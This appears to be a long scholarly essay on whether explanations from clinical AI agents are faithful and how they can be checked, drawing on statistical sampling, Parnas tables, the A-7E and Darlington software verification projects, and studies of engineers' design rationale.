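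Parnas's design rationales were rationalizing explanations, and the case for transfer succeeds for explanations of that kind. A doctor deciding whether to accept a refusal can use a true and sufficient reason wherever it came from. But the argument does not support process explanations, because Parnas could learn how a program worked from the tables and the code. An engineer trying to find out why an agent refuses so many patients over 80 has no such alternative, and a rationalizing explanation would mislead her if she mistook it for a process explanation.

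The word "because" can turn an explanation into a claim about the agent, as in "We refused because your filtration rate is 26." A checker can verify both claims in "Your filtration rate is 26, and the label rules out metformin below 30," since they concern only the patient and the label. A cautious team could require this second wording until it had evidence for the claim about the agent.

### Explanations that ignore the agent

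Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built a system that deliberately produced rationalizing explanations. They wanted a game-playing agent to explain its moves as a person would, and stated that the explanations need not reflect how the agent really decided. The agent played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river without being hit or drowning.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave the researchers 225 pairs of actions and remarks. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules for which remarks fit which situations, and used its sentences to train a translation network. The network received the state of the game before a move, the move, and the state afterwards, but nothing about how the agent had valued its options. It therefore had roughly as much information about the agent as a checker who looks at a single case.

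Depending on the map, the network's remark matched the right rule of the grammar in 69% to 80% of test cases, against 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. A program scored each remark by finding the most similar sentence from the grammar and checking which rule had produced it. Ehsan and colleagues had thus set a criterion in advance and checked free text against it with little effort, at least for a simple game.

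In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots doing the same task in the same way. One robot rationalized its moves, one only announced them, and one displayed numbers. The participants were significantly more satisfied with the rationalizing robot than with the others. One participant wrote that its remarks let them "get into" its mind, although the network that wrote the remarks had no access to the robot's decision process. Ehsan and colleagues recommended adding other techniques where people need deeper or more accurate explanations. Their experiment measured satisfaction in a game, so it cannot show how doctors would react. It does give good reason not to accept users' satisfaction as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

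### How much a sample can establish

No hospital can check every explanation an agent will produce, so it has to rely on a sample. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that reviewers check *n* cases and find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 cases would all pass slightly less than 5% of the time, so reviewers who find no failures in 300 cases can put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

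*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the corresponding figures for safety functions that software performs on demand. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to collect the 95% sample if every request produced an explanation and requests arrived at the same rate as at Utah's renewal service, which received 2,317 in nine months.

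| Failure rate below | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence | Time at Utah's pace (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | Almost 10 years |

Reviewers who find one failure need about 470 cases to support the same 1% bound, compared with 300 if they find none. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each explanation, reviewing 30,000 would take 5,000 hours.

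The calculation depends on assumptions that Ladkin and Littlewood insist on strictly:

- **Independence.** The result of one case must not affect another. Thirty renewals for the same patient tell reviewers less than renewals for thirty patients.
- **The same mix of cases.** Future patients must come from an identical distribution, not just a similar one. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the test history, even a perfect history gives no warning of it.
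- **A constant failure rate.** A new version of the model may have a different rate, so the count starts again.
- **No memory between cases.** The output must depend only on the current input. If an agent remembers earlier conversations, engineers have to reset it each time or count the whole history as the input.
- **Perfect detection.** Reviewers must notice every failure.

Perfect detection is a demanding assumption even for accuracy, since a tired reviewer can miss a wrong date, and it is the main obstacle for faithfulness. If a test catches only half of all unfaithful explanations, 300 clean cases put the rate below 2%, instead of the 1% that perfect detection would give. If reviewers see only one case at a time, with its patient, decision and explanation, they cannot recognize an unfaithful explanation that is accurate and justified, so even 30,000 such reviews would put no bound on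 how often these explanations occur.

### Parnas, Rudin and London on opaque systems

Parnas was hostile to AI methods. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, he wrote, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." He classed machine learning as heuristic, meaning it relies on rules of thumb that don't always give the right answer. He wanted developers to document where a program applies, and thought a trustworthy program would warn users whenever they went outside that range.

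Parnas allowed a program to use heuristics to choose among solutions that the specification already accepts, or to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) reduced this to the rule that the correctness of the results must not depend on the correctness of heuristic choices. A renewal service could follow the rule if the metformin table determined the decision and a language model only chose among wordings that all met the explanation requirement. A learned sepsis predictor could not, because the correctness of its alarms depends on the function it has learned.

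The Communications of the ACM column also describes how AI researchers once tried to write character-recognition programs by asking people how they told an "8" from a "B". The rules people gave consistently failed in tests. People could do the task but couldn't explain how. This also counts against human experts' accounts of their own reasoning, including doctors' accounts. Parnas would presumably reply that people can use rules of thumb safely, since most of them won't do something stupid just because a rule requires it, whereas a computer will.

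Parts of the column are out of date. Parnas described character recognition as unsolved and thought that conventional algorithms generally outperformed neural networks, a view that is hard to reconcile with MAI-DxO's lead over physicians. His worry about trust still applies, because it never depended on poor average performance. He thought that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them and may not notice a failure.

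The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares his distrust of opaque models but accepts learning from data. In 2019 she argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her argument that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model," so nobody would need the original. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues draw a similar contrast between interpretable systems, in which a readable function makes the decisions, and explainable ones, in which a black box makes them and a readable function only approximates it.

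Rudin's argument is convincing for explanations of a whole model but less so for explanations of one case. A program with five hundred written rules may refuse a patient because of one of them, and quoting that rule is a faithful explanation much shorter than the program. It is less clear whether a large neural network's decisions have short faithful explanations, since thousands of small influences may have contributed. Using an interpretable model, as she recommends, would still meet the hardest condition for faithfulness, because a checker can read its rules, but the model may be less accurate.

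The philosopher Alex John London thought this loss could be unacceptable. He pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons, for example, long preferred radical mastectomy, until clinical trials disproved the theory of how breast cancer recurs on which they had relied. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation when knowledge of causes is so incomplete, and called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice." He wanted regulators to limit each system to tasks it had been shown to perform accurately, much as they approve a drug for particular uses.

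London's argument is strongest where outcomes are common and arrive quickly. A hospital learns within days whether most sepsis alarms were right, but a rare harm from renewing a prescription might take tens of thousands of renewals to show up. An agent's average accuracy also gives a doctor no guidance when she disagrees with it about a particular patient. Hatherley and colleagues list this among the ethical problems of black boxes.

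Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answered the charge of lethal prejudice in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. An earlier version of the paper argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build one. The point has some force, because an accurate system saves nobody if doctors ignore it. But it makes the value of interpretability depend on clinicians' preferences, and the Frogger experiment suggests that people can like explanations that reveal nothing about the system.

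In a 2025 reply, Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations of black boxes even when they don't reproduce the model's reasoning. They argue that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments, and that scientific models can aid understanding although they are literally false. As evidence, they cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

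That evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion. Someone who can predict what happens when the filtration rate rises can tell Agent K from Agent A, so an explanation that gives her this ability is faithful in the respect that matters. The defense works for simplified or incomplete explanations, but not for a fluent message about kidneys from an agent that used age. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining case explanations with Theunissen and Browning's "institutional explanations," which cover the design decisions behind a system and what its makers did to avoid bias. Doctors would then get the design rationale along with the case explanation.

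### Documenting the intended behavior before training

Developers can write the design rationale for a learned model before the model exists. *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) proposes that developers answer eight questions during development and record their reasons. The questions ask what the model is for, which examples of desired behavior the training data should contain, which features are relevant, what kinds of pattern the model should use, how to compare competing models, which search method to use, what form the output should take, and how to evaluate the model in actual use.

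Enni and Assent called the result a "pre hoc" explanation and compared it to preregistration, in which scientists record their plan before running a study. A sepsis team might write that it expects the predicted risk to rise with signs of organ failure and not to depend on the patient's ward. If the ward appeared in a later explanation of a prediction, the team would know that either the model or the explanation was wrong. The notes would also help the team distinguish mistakes in the design from mistakes in its implementation.

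This would supply a criterion fixed in advance, which most case explanations lack. But that criterion could not establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because the notes record what the developers intended and training may produce something else. Enni and Assent illustrated their method with an invented image-recognition project and reported no trial of it with developers, but they mention a real case of this problem. Researchers had assumed that a widely used kind of image-recognition network identified objects by combining simple shapes into more complex ones. Experiments then showed that these networks relied heavily on texture. An explanation that cited an object's shape would have matched the researchers' expectations but could still have misrepresented how the network identified the object.

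## Case reports from safety-critical projects

Enni and Assent wanted developers to write down the intended behavior before training, but a hospital that has already bought a learned agent is too late for that. Engineers faced the same problem in two of the best-known projects in Parnas's tradition, the Navy's A-7E aircraft and the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. Both had working software but no adequate statement of what it should do, so the engineers wrote the documents afterwards.

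### The A-7E requirements document

In the late 1970s, the US Naval Research Laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center set out to rebuild the A-7's flight program, which handled navigation and calculated when to release weapons. The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, but the old one had no requirements document. *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) describes how hard it was to write one, even with a working program and experienced maintainers. None of the existing documents was entirely accurate. Nobody could answer every question, and people sometimes gave different answers to the same one. The team could settle some points only by experimenting with the system.

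The document came out in 1978 and condensed several shelves of paper into 500 pages. It covers 70 inputs and 95 outputs and has mostly the same sections that Parnas and Clements later recommended. Developing and applying the techniques took about 17 person-months.

The writers first tried to express each output as a mathematical function of the inputs, but this kept forcing them to mention intermediate values from the old program, which would have meant describing its implementation. They switched to describing outputs in terms of the aircraft's situation. For example, one output must change when the aircraft crosses 70° latitude, however the program detects the crossing. The metformin table works the same way, and engineers could write such a table for a learned agent without knowing anything about its internal values.

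They also listed fundamental assumptions, which they expected to stay true whatever else changed. When shown the list, the program's maintainers rejected all but four of the assumptions, and the rejected ones became possible changes instead. One rejected assumption was that the computer would calculate weapon release for only one target at a time. Heninger thought the exercise worked because reviewers recognize an error much more easily than an omission.

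Before the document existed, testers had to work out from the code what the program was supposed to do, which made it hard to find errors in the code. The maintainers planned to take their tests from the tables instead. *Software Requirements for the A-7E Aircraft* (Alspaugh, Faulk and colleagues, 1992) confirms that the document became the authority for testing. The team kept it under configuration control, tracking and approving every change, and continued to revise it until December 1988. Atlee's *Parnas Tables* reports that the software manager for the Air Force's A-7D had his own team adapt the document for that aircraft.

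Even so, pilots who reviewed the document found hundreds of errors of detail, Atlee reports. Heitmeyer's *Software Cost Reduction* reports that in 1996 a software tool found 17 missing cases and 57 ambiguities in the document's tables, although two independent teams had already inspected it. Parnas tables are supposed to rule out these faults. In a 1998 Rockwell study, tools found 28 errors in a flight guidance specification that the project leader had considered the team's best effort. If careful reviewers miss gaps in a table, they probably also miss weaknesses in written reasons, which no tool checks.

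### Darlington: writing tables from finished code

Darlington's two shutdown systems were the first software-based safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant. Each could stop the reactor in an accident, and different teams had designed them differently to make them less likely to fail together. *Parnas Tables*, a set of slides by Kelly, a retired power company employee who had worked on the verification, lists about 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal in the systems.

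The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised concerns in 1987, after the company had written the code and tested it extensively. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) calls the testing surprisingly rigorous but says the requirements documents lacked detail. Kelly adds that many design documents did not exist.

Kurt Asmis, who headed the regulator's division for such software, later explained why good test results did not satisfy the regulator. Engineers who test a containment building at 1.15 times its design pressure can expect it to hold at every lower pressure. But two successful software tests at neighboring values guarantee nothing about the values between them, as Asmis pointed out in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. Backup copies of a program repeat its errors, and even separate teams of programmers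 tend to make related mistakes.

The regulator turned to Parnas for advice. The power company, Ontario Hydro, had already tried another verification method, which the regulator considered inadequate, and the company reluctantly accepted Parnas's procedure. Kelly estimated that each day of delay would have cost about $1.8 million in interest on the station's construction and $3.8 million to $6.8 million in lost electricity sales.

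The procedure had four steps, which the companies and the regulator followed for each shutdown system:

1. One team wrote a mathematically precise description of the required behavior, using tables. It drew on the existing requirements and design documents and on what specialists knew about the reactor.
2. A second team wrote tables from the code, one subprogram at a time. These tables gave the outputs directly in terms of the inputs and left out the program's intermediate variables.
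3. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables. Where they differed mathematically, it worked out whether the behavior would differ as well.
4. The regulator met representatives of the power company and the reactor's manufacturer for a walkthrough of the results, with an independent consultant as moderator.

In the metformin example, suppose a programmer had stored missing blood tests as 0, so that the code refused every patient without a test. An analyst working from the code would write "refuse" for a renewal with no test result. The requirements table has "refer to clinician" in that cell, so comparing the two would expose the fault even if no tester had thought to try a patient without a blood test. The analyst has not worked on the requirements table, which helps because someone who knows what the code should do may read it as doing that.

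Even small programs produced a lot of paper. Kelly gives the example of a routine that averaged power readings. Its listing had 433 lines, most of them comments and only 34 executable. The routine's tables would take up about 21 pages, and the complete set filled 24 two-inch binders.

The teams did nearly all of this by hand. Parnas had written that inspectors need quiet time to think, with breaks, and with evenings and weekends off. Kelly and many of his colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, and their breaks were usually trips to a convenience store. Working this way would have made it harder to notice a subtle difference between two tables.

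Kelly estimated the cost at about $18 million by multiplying 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, presumably 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. A later slide gives a figure of more than $30 million. Atlee gives 35 person-years, well below the 60 that Kelly's calculation seems to imply, so none of these figures is reliable to better than about a factor of two.

In 1990 the regulator granted Darlington a conditional license. It was satisfied that the shutdown systems would work safely, but it allowed no changes to them, because checking even a small change could have required repeating the whole verification. Ontario Hydro also had to redesign the software within a few years to make it easier to maintain.

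Darlington is the closest precedent for documenting a clinical agent that already exists. It shows that engineers can work out precisely what a finished program does and compare that with what it should do. The published accounts do not describe anyone working out the programmers' reasons. A maintainer could learn from the binders exactly when the software would shut down the reactor, but might still have to guess why a programmer chose one calculation over another.

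### Whether the verification improved safety

Kelly concluded that the company had spent more than $30 million "with no increase in safety." He thought the teams had concentrated on meeting the requirements and neglected the objectives behind them. He also thought they had ignored real issues, namely the operating system's kernel, the compiler, timing, and the computer's arithmetic.

Parnas (2005) gave a different account in *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*. He said that the Darlington inspection had found serious errors in safety-critical programs after years of testing, and he mentioned 218 discrepancies at an unnamed nuclear plant after six years of careful testing. Discrepancies between tables are not necessarily dangerous, however, and according to Atlee, the Darlington teams found relatively few important ones but gained confidence in the code. None of the three lists the errors,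 so it is hard to tell whether Kelly's or Parnas's account is more accurate.

Asmis responded to the complaint about compilers by explaining that programmers had written the code by hand from informal descriptions in ordinary language, so the regulator expected mistakes there and demanded a rigorous inspection. The compilers had a good record in service, so the regulator was content to check them through testing. This seems a sensible use of limited effort, but it doesn't deal with timing or arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) acknowledges that engineers still had to verify both by hand in the later redesign.

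Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what verification is for. If the software was already correct, checking it could not make the reactor safer. But the regulator had to decide whether to let the reactor run, and it had no convincing evidence either way until the verification. Kelly partly accepted this, writing, "Correctness is not enough. You must demonstrate correctness." A hospital deciding whether to use a diagnostic agent is in much the same position, and would have reason to pay for a check even if the check found nothing wrong.

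Lawford and Wassyng object that people cite the cost of the original project to dismiss tables altogether. They argue that any formal method would have struggled with software whose developers had not planned for verification. This is plausible, though nobody tried a second formal method on the same code and recorded what it cost.

### The redesign, and reasons in the standards

Ontario Hydro carried out the redesign in the 1990s, and Wassyng and colleagues regard it as the fairer test of the method. This time, engineers wrote tables for the requirements first and then for the design. They verified the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which replaced one very large comparison with two smaller ones.

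The redesigned software for one of the systems had 60 modules and 40,000 lines, including comments. Lawford and Wassyng report that software tools proved that about 70% of more than 200 blocks in the designs were correct, and engineers argued for the rest by hand. After any change to the documents, the tools could repeat all their proofs overnight, and the list of failed proofs showed what the change had affected. Engineers also had to do the tools' work by hand, because an undetected fault in a tool could have hidden a fault in the software.

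The team also prepared for likely changes by defining constants as ranges and verifying the design for the whole range. In the metformin service, engineers who had verified the software for any limit from 25 to 40 could later move the limit from 30 to 35 without a new proof. When the work was finished, the regulator chose a slice of it to review in detail. The developers could not prepare for the review because they didn't know which slice the regulator would choose.

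The company's internal standards for the redesign set out what engineers should do, why they should do it, and why in that particular way. Wassyng and colleagues recall significant criticism from software engineers who thought a standard should cover only what to do. They still defend the practice and want explicit rationale in the requirements, design, code, standards and certification process.

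Wassyng and Lawford (2005) explain in *Software tools for safety-critical software development* that the redesign also required verifiers to identify any behavior in the design that went beyond the requirements. Verifiers then had to justify that behavior and show that it could not interfere with the required behavior.

Wassyng and Lawford are defending their own work, since Wassyng helped carry out the original verification and both wrote about the redesign from experience. Their case for the later process is still fairly strong on maintenance, because repeating proofs overnight is an obvious improvement on filling 24 binders again. It is weaker on cost, because they give no total for the redesign to compare with Kelly's. They support written rationale with their own experience and what they call current thinking in the field.

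### Cheaper proofs and learned weights

Kelly thought formal methods would be affordable only with tools, and the tools have improved much since then. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs about programs, and a separate program can check every step. Engineers could probably repeat the Darlington comparison today for a small fraction of the original cost.

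A proof covers only the property that someone has stated, so making proofs easier to produce does not resolve Kelly's complaint about objectives. Engineers could prove that a renewal program never crashes with a memory error, and the program could still approve metformin for the wrong patients.

Learned agents pose a further difficulty. A proof about ordinary code can use the program's text, in which each statement has a defined meaning and many variables stand for something an engineer can name. The software that runs a learned model is also ordinary code, and engineers might well prove that it multiplies the model's weights correctly. But whether the agent refuses patients because of their kidneys or their age depends on the values of those weights, so the software could multiply them correctly and still apply a bad rule.

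In principle, analysts could apply Darlington's second step to the weights and write a table of what the model does. A tiny network, vastly smaller than a language model, might take ten measurements from a patient and have a single layer of 100 units. Each unit outputs zero until a weighted sum of the measurements passes a threshold, and then its output rises linearly. Each unit divides the possible patients into two groups, and together the 100 units can divide them into as many as 19 trillion regions, each with its own formula for the network's output. The table would cover every case exactly once, as a Parnas table should, but nobody could read it or compare it with a clinical guideline.

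Researchers can sometimes skip the table and prove one property of a network directly, for instance that the predicted risk of sepsis never falls when lactate rises and everything else stays the same. Better provers will probably extend such results to larger models, but someone still has to state the property. At Darlington, specialists who understood the reactor could write down everything the software should do. Doctors can do this for metformin and kidney function, but for sepsis they can state only scattered properties like the one about lactate.

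### Aviation rules that ask for reasons

The engineers at Darlington chose to write reasons into their standards. In aviation, official guidance recommends written reasons for requirements in general, and the main software standard makes them mandatory for one kind.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published the *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* by Lempia and Miller in 2009. It builds on the four-variable model, and its recommended practices include providing rationale. One of its worked examples is the thermostat of an infant incubator.

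The nurse sets a desired temperature range, which must lie between 97 °F and 100 °F, and the handbook gives a reason for each limit. Below 97 °F, the baby may lose too much heat. Above 100 °F, the baby's own temperature may rise enough for doctors to suspect a fever and order invasive tests for an infection that isn't there. A pediatrician who knows nothing about software could confirm or dispute either reason.

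Another requirement gives the thermostat six seconds to switch the heater on or off. The recorded reason is that a closed incubator warms or cools by at most 1 °F a minute, so in six seconds its temperature can change by no more than 0.1 °F, the accuracy the system needs. If the manufacturer later fits a heater that warms the incubator twice as fast, engineers can work out from this reason that the limit should drop to three seconds. Without it, they would see only the six-second limit and might leave it unchanged.

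DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, requires developers to state why each derived requirement exists. A derived requirement is one that developers add during their work and that either does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specifies behavior beyond it. Developers must also pass each one to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

In the renewal service, for example, a programmer might decide that the software should send a request to a clinician after three failed attempts to reach the laboratory's records, though no doctor asked for that number. Under a rule like DO-178C's, the programmer would have to explain the number, and a safety assessor could ask how long a patient might wait for her tablets. Without the rule, such decisions would stay in the code, where people who understand the medical risk are unlikely to see them.

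Learned agents acquire many behaviors that nobody required. Agent A's refusal of everyone over 80 goes beyond the metformin table, so a rule of this kind would require a reason for it. But the developers did not add the behavior deliberately and may not know about it. They would have to discover it by testing before they could justify or remove it. Saying that the training data produced it would explain its origin but give no reason to keep it.

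Less evidence is available for medical devices. Atlee lists the manufacturer Medtronic among the organizations that adopted the A-7E style of requirements, but gives no details or results. Wassyng and colleagues report that by 2011 the FDA had asked companies seeking approval for insulin pumps to submit a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a product is safe. They supported the idea but warned that reviewers had little theory for weighing one combination of evidence against another. Because it argues for the safety of the whole pump, a safety case is closer to a design rationale than to an explanation of why the pump gave a patient a particular dose.

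### What single projects can establish

The A-7E project was supposed to compare the old and new flight programs. Heninger wrote that both would go through the same acceptance tests, and that engineers would compare how much memory and time they used and how easy they were to change. However, according to the University of Washington's *The A-7 Project*, the project gathered little data about actual changes. Alspaugh and colleagues cite a 1982 report with three years of change data, but the data concern the requirements document, so they could not show whether maintainers changed the new program more easily than the old one.

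There is no comparison at Darlington either, because both shutdown systems went through the same verification. Nobody knows what the company would have found if it had spent $18 million on more testing. Most of the accounts also come from people who designed the method, ordered its use or worked on the project. Teams whose documentation effort failed have less reason to publish. Kelly's slides are valuable partly because he took part and was unimpressed.

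Such reports can still show that a practice is possible. The Darlington project produced precise tables for 20,000 lines of finished code and persuaded a regulator with them, which one could reasonably have doubted beforehand. Developers can also write large sets of tables for new software, since Heitmeyer reports that the requirements document for the C-130J transport aircraft had more than 1,000.

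The 74 faults that the tool found in the A-7E tables are stronger evidence, because people had already inspected those tables. But the figure counts only faults the reviewers had missed. It excludes any errors they had caught that the tool could not have recognized, such as a wrong altitude in an otherwise complete table.

The evidence is weakest on whether written design rationale helps maintainers. Neither project tested whether maintainers who were given the rationale changed the program better than maintainers without it.

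## Experiments and surveys on whether written rationale helps engineers

Several researchers have compared engineers who have the designers' reasons with engineers who don't, which the A-7E and Darlington projects did not do. Those who had the reasons generally did better but seldom worked faster. Studies of engineers at work are less encouraging. Many engineers who say they value written reasons don't record them, and much of what they ask about an old design is not about the reasons for it.

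### Decisions after the requirements change

In the most detailed report, *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006), Falessi, Cantone and Becker asked 50 master's students in Rome to take over the design of an imaginary hospital management system with sensors and handheld devices. In the scenario, the original designers had left and the requirements had since changed. Each student reconsidered two design decisions, one documented with only the chosen option and the other with the reasons for the choice as well.

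The reasons took the form of scores. For each decision, the designers rate how important every goal is and how well each option meets it. The benefit of option *a* is the sum

*B(a)* = *w*₁ *f*₁*(a)* + *w*₂ *f*₂*(a)* + …

where *w*₁ is the importance of the first goal and *f*₁*(a)* is how well option *a* meets it. Suppose the metformin service can get kidney results either from a laboratory network or from a photo of the report that the patient uploads. At first the team cares more about reliable values than about reaching every patient. Later the state tells the service to accept patients whose laboratories are not on the network, so the team raises the importance of the second goal from 2 to 4.

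| | Importance before | Importance after | Laboratory network | Patient's photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Reaches every patient | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Benefit before the change** | | | 19 | 16 |
| **Benefit after the change** | | | 23 | 26 |

An engineer who inherited only the words "laboratory network" would have to redo the whole comparison, but with these scores they can change one number and see that the photo has become the better option.

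The students first decided alone and then met in teams of five, which reconsidered all their members' decisions.

| | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: correct decisions | 86% | 64% |
| Individuals: average time | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Teams: correct decisions | 67% | 11% |
| Teams: average time | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both differences in correctness were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but neither difference in time was. The team result comes from only nine teams and amounts to six correct decisions against one. Each team's decision combined five separate ones, and the low scores suggest that all five had to be right. If so, students who were each right 64% of the time would all be right in 11% of teams by chance alone (0.64⁵), compared with 47% for students who were each right 86% of the time. Most of the gap between teams may therefore come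 from compounding the gap between individuals, with discussion contributing little.

A bigger problem is that Falessi and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they counted the option participants chose most often as "correct". They also judged this option to be the most useful in every case. Students who could see the scores could use them to find that option directly. Part of the improvement may have come from the documents leading people to agree. Agreement doesn't show that they chose well, since engineers can also agree on a bad limit for metformin.

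The researchers also dropped eight students and one team who had rounded off all their data. Among the remaining 42 students, the individual result is a difference between roughly 36 correct decisions and 27.

In a training session, students took an average of 17 minutes to document a decision from scratch and 3 minutes to update the document after a change. Since the documents saved no time later, only better decisions could justify the time spent writing them. If someone consults each document once, the figures imply about 80 minutes of writing for every additional correct decision. That would be worthwhile for a decision about a shutdown system but probably too long for the layout of a settings page.

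### Predicting changes and understanding a design

In an experiment from 2000, which Falessi and colleagues cite as a predecessor, 17 people from industry and universities worked out what a change would affect in two complex embedded systems. Some of them had a document, written after the fact, that explained the architecture. For one system, the participants with the document were significantly faster and more often correct. For the other, the results were inconclusive. With so few participants, that could mean either that the document didn't help or that the experiment was too small to show that it did.

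The favorable result suggests that reasons can be useful even if nobody recorded them at the time, which matters for finished systems like Darlington's.

Shahin, Liang and Li (2014) tested how well 10 professionals and 11 students understood an architecture. Participants who could read the design decisions and the reasons for them understood it better but took just as long. This fits the result from Rome. The time spent reading the reasons may cancel out any time they save.

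In all three experiments, the participants read reasons that someone else had supplied. Writing reasons may help in a different way, by making designers think. In *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, 10 experienced architects produced designs, some using a method for capturing their reasons as they worked. Better rationale was correlated with better designs, and the group that used the method did better. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because a good architect is likely to produce both a good design and a good explanation of it. The comparison between groups is more informative, though 10 architects is a very small sample.

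*Improving Software Design Reasoning* tested a simpler aid, a set of cards reminding designers to reason about their choices. Six of 12 student teams and two of five professional teams received the cards. In both groups, teams with cards reasoned more about their designs than teams without them. According to the paper, designers can also write a rationale to fit a decision they have already made by instinct, so a design with recorded reasons may still be poorly reasoned.

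If much of the benefit comes from thinking before deciding, an explanation that an agent generates after deciding a case cannot provide that part of the benefit. The agent's developers could still benefit from recording their own reasons while making their choices.

### What engineers ask about a design

Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993) analyzed the questions designers asked one another in real design meetings at three organizations to learn what they want to know about a design. Most questions were about the requirements, especially what the software was supposed to do. The designers seldom asked for the reasons behind a decision.

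This doesn't show that reasons are useless. People in a design meeting often remember why they made the earlier decisions, whereas a maintainer who arrives five years later has no such memory. Engineers may also stop asking questions that nobody can answer.

Karsenty (1996) studied a situation closer to the maintainer's. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, by Sutcliffe and Ryan, describes how designers reusing an earlier mechanical design received documents that explained the solution and the reasons for it. The designers found answers to 41% of their questions in these documents, including questions about the reasons for decisions and about alternatives. The other 59% included questions about the properties of interfaces and how the device carried out its functions.

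Other accounts apply the 41% only to questions about reasons. That would be a much worse result, because the documents would have failed to answer most of the questions they were written for. The shortfall is less surprising on Sutcliffe and Ryan's reading, because a rationale document isn't the natural place to look up how an interface behaves.

Written reasons can supplement a description of a system's behavior, but they are a poor substitute for one. An engineer who takes over the metformin service needs to know what it does when a blood test is missing before she needs to know why the team chose that response. Learned agents usually come without a full description of their behavior, so a doctor or engineer may turn to the reasons for information that engineers working on conventional software would get elsewhere.

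### Why engineers leave reasons out

In *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008) analyzed replies from 81 software designers and architects with an average of 17 years in the industry. About 85% considered rationale important for justifying a design, and 63% said they documented it.

They recorded some kinds of reasons more than others. The table gives the share of respondents who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

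| Kind of reason | Important | Often used | Often recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 74% | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits | 90% | 85% | 69% |
| Tradeoffs between options | 64% | 64% | 49% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85% | 85% | 47% |
| Weaknesses | 62% | 56% | 36% |

Designers recorded benefits almost twice as often as weaknesses, and Tang and colleagues suspected that they tended to present good news. Most respondents considered how sure they were that a design would work, but fewer than half regularly wrote it down. This is also worrying for safety, because a later reader could not tell a well-tested choice from a guess. Parnas and Clements wanted designers to record every rejected option, but 36% of the respondents rarely or never did so.

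These designers knew their reasons, or at least thought they did, but still left out many of the reasons against their choices. Their notes could be accurate in every sentence and still give a misleading picture of the decision. Requiring a clinical agent to explain its output would create the same problem if the explanation had to include only reasons in favor of that output. A better requirement might also include the strongest evidence in the record against the output.

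When Tang and colleagues asked why respondents did not document rationale, 60.5% named a lack of time or budget, 42% a lack of standards, and 30% a lack of suitable tools. Only 10% said that documenting it was not useful. One respondent mentioned the fear of a long cycle of design reviews, which is an understandable reason not to disclose a weakness. Designers have less freedom to skip documenting rationale where standards exist, as in aviation's rule on derived requirements.

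The survey probably makes engineers' documentation habits look better than they are. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and former students, who passed the invitation on, and only 23% of the people invited replied. Those who cared about documentation were more likely to reply. Respondents also described their own habits, and nobody inspected their documents.

Sutcliffe and Ryan saw that interest can fade quickly. In 1997 they reported on a study in which they taught about a dozen software designers from one company a notation called QOC ("questions, options and criteria"). Designers using QOC write down a question, list the possible answers, and link each answer to the criteria for and against it. After about 20 minutes of teaching, the group had 15 minutes to sketch the choices for a safety device to prevent a gas jet from causing an explosion.

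Almost a third of what the participants said was about the notation itself, such as whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Although they were designing a safety device, they ran out of time before linking the criterion "reliable" to any option. The six who gave feedback rated the notation 5 out of 7 on average for ease of learning, but only 3 for usefulness in their field.

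Eight months later, none of the designers had used QOC, and none expected to use it again. Of the seven who explained why they hadn't used it, five said they had no opportunity and two called the notation inappropriate. They mostly added features to existing software, and they complained that even small problems produced enormous diagrams.

A 20-minute lesson was too short for a good test of the notation, and no manager had asked the designers to keep using it. But their complaints about time and tools match those reported in the survey.

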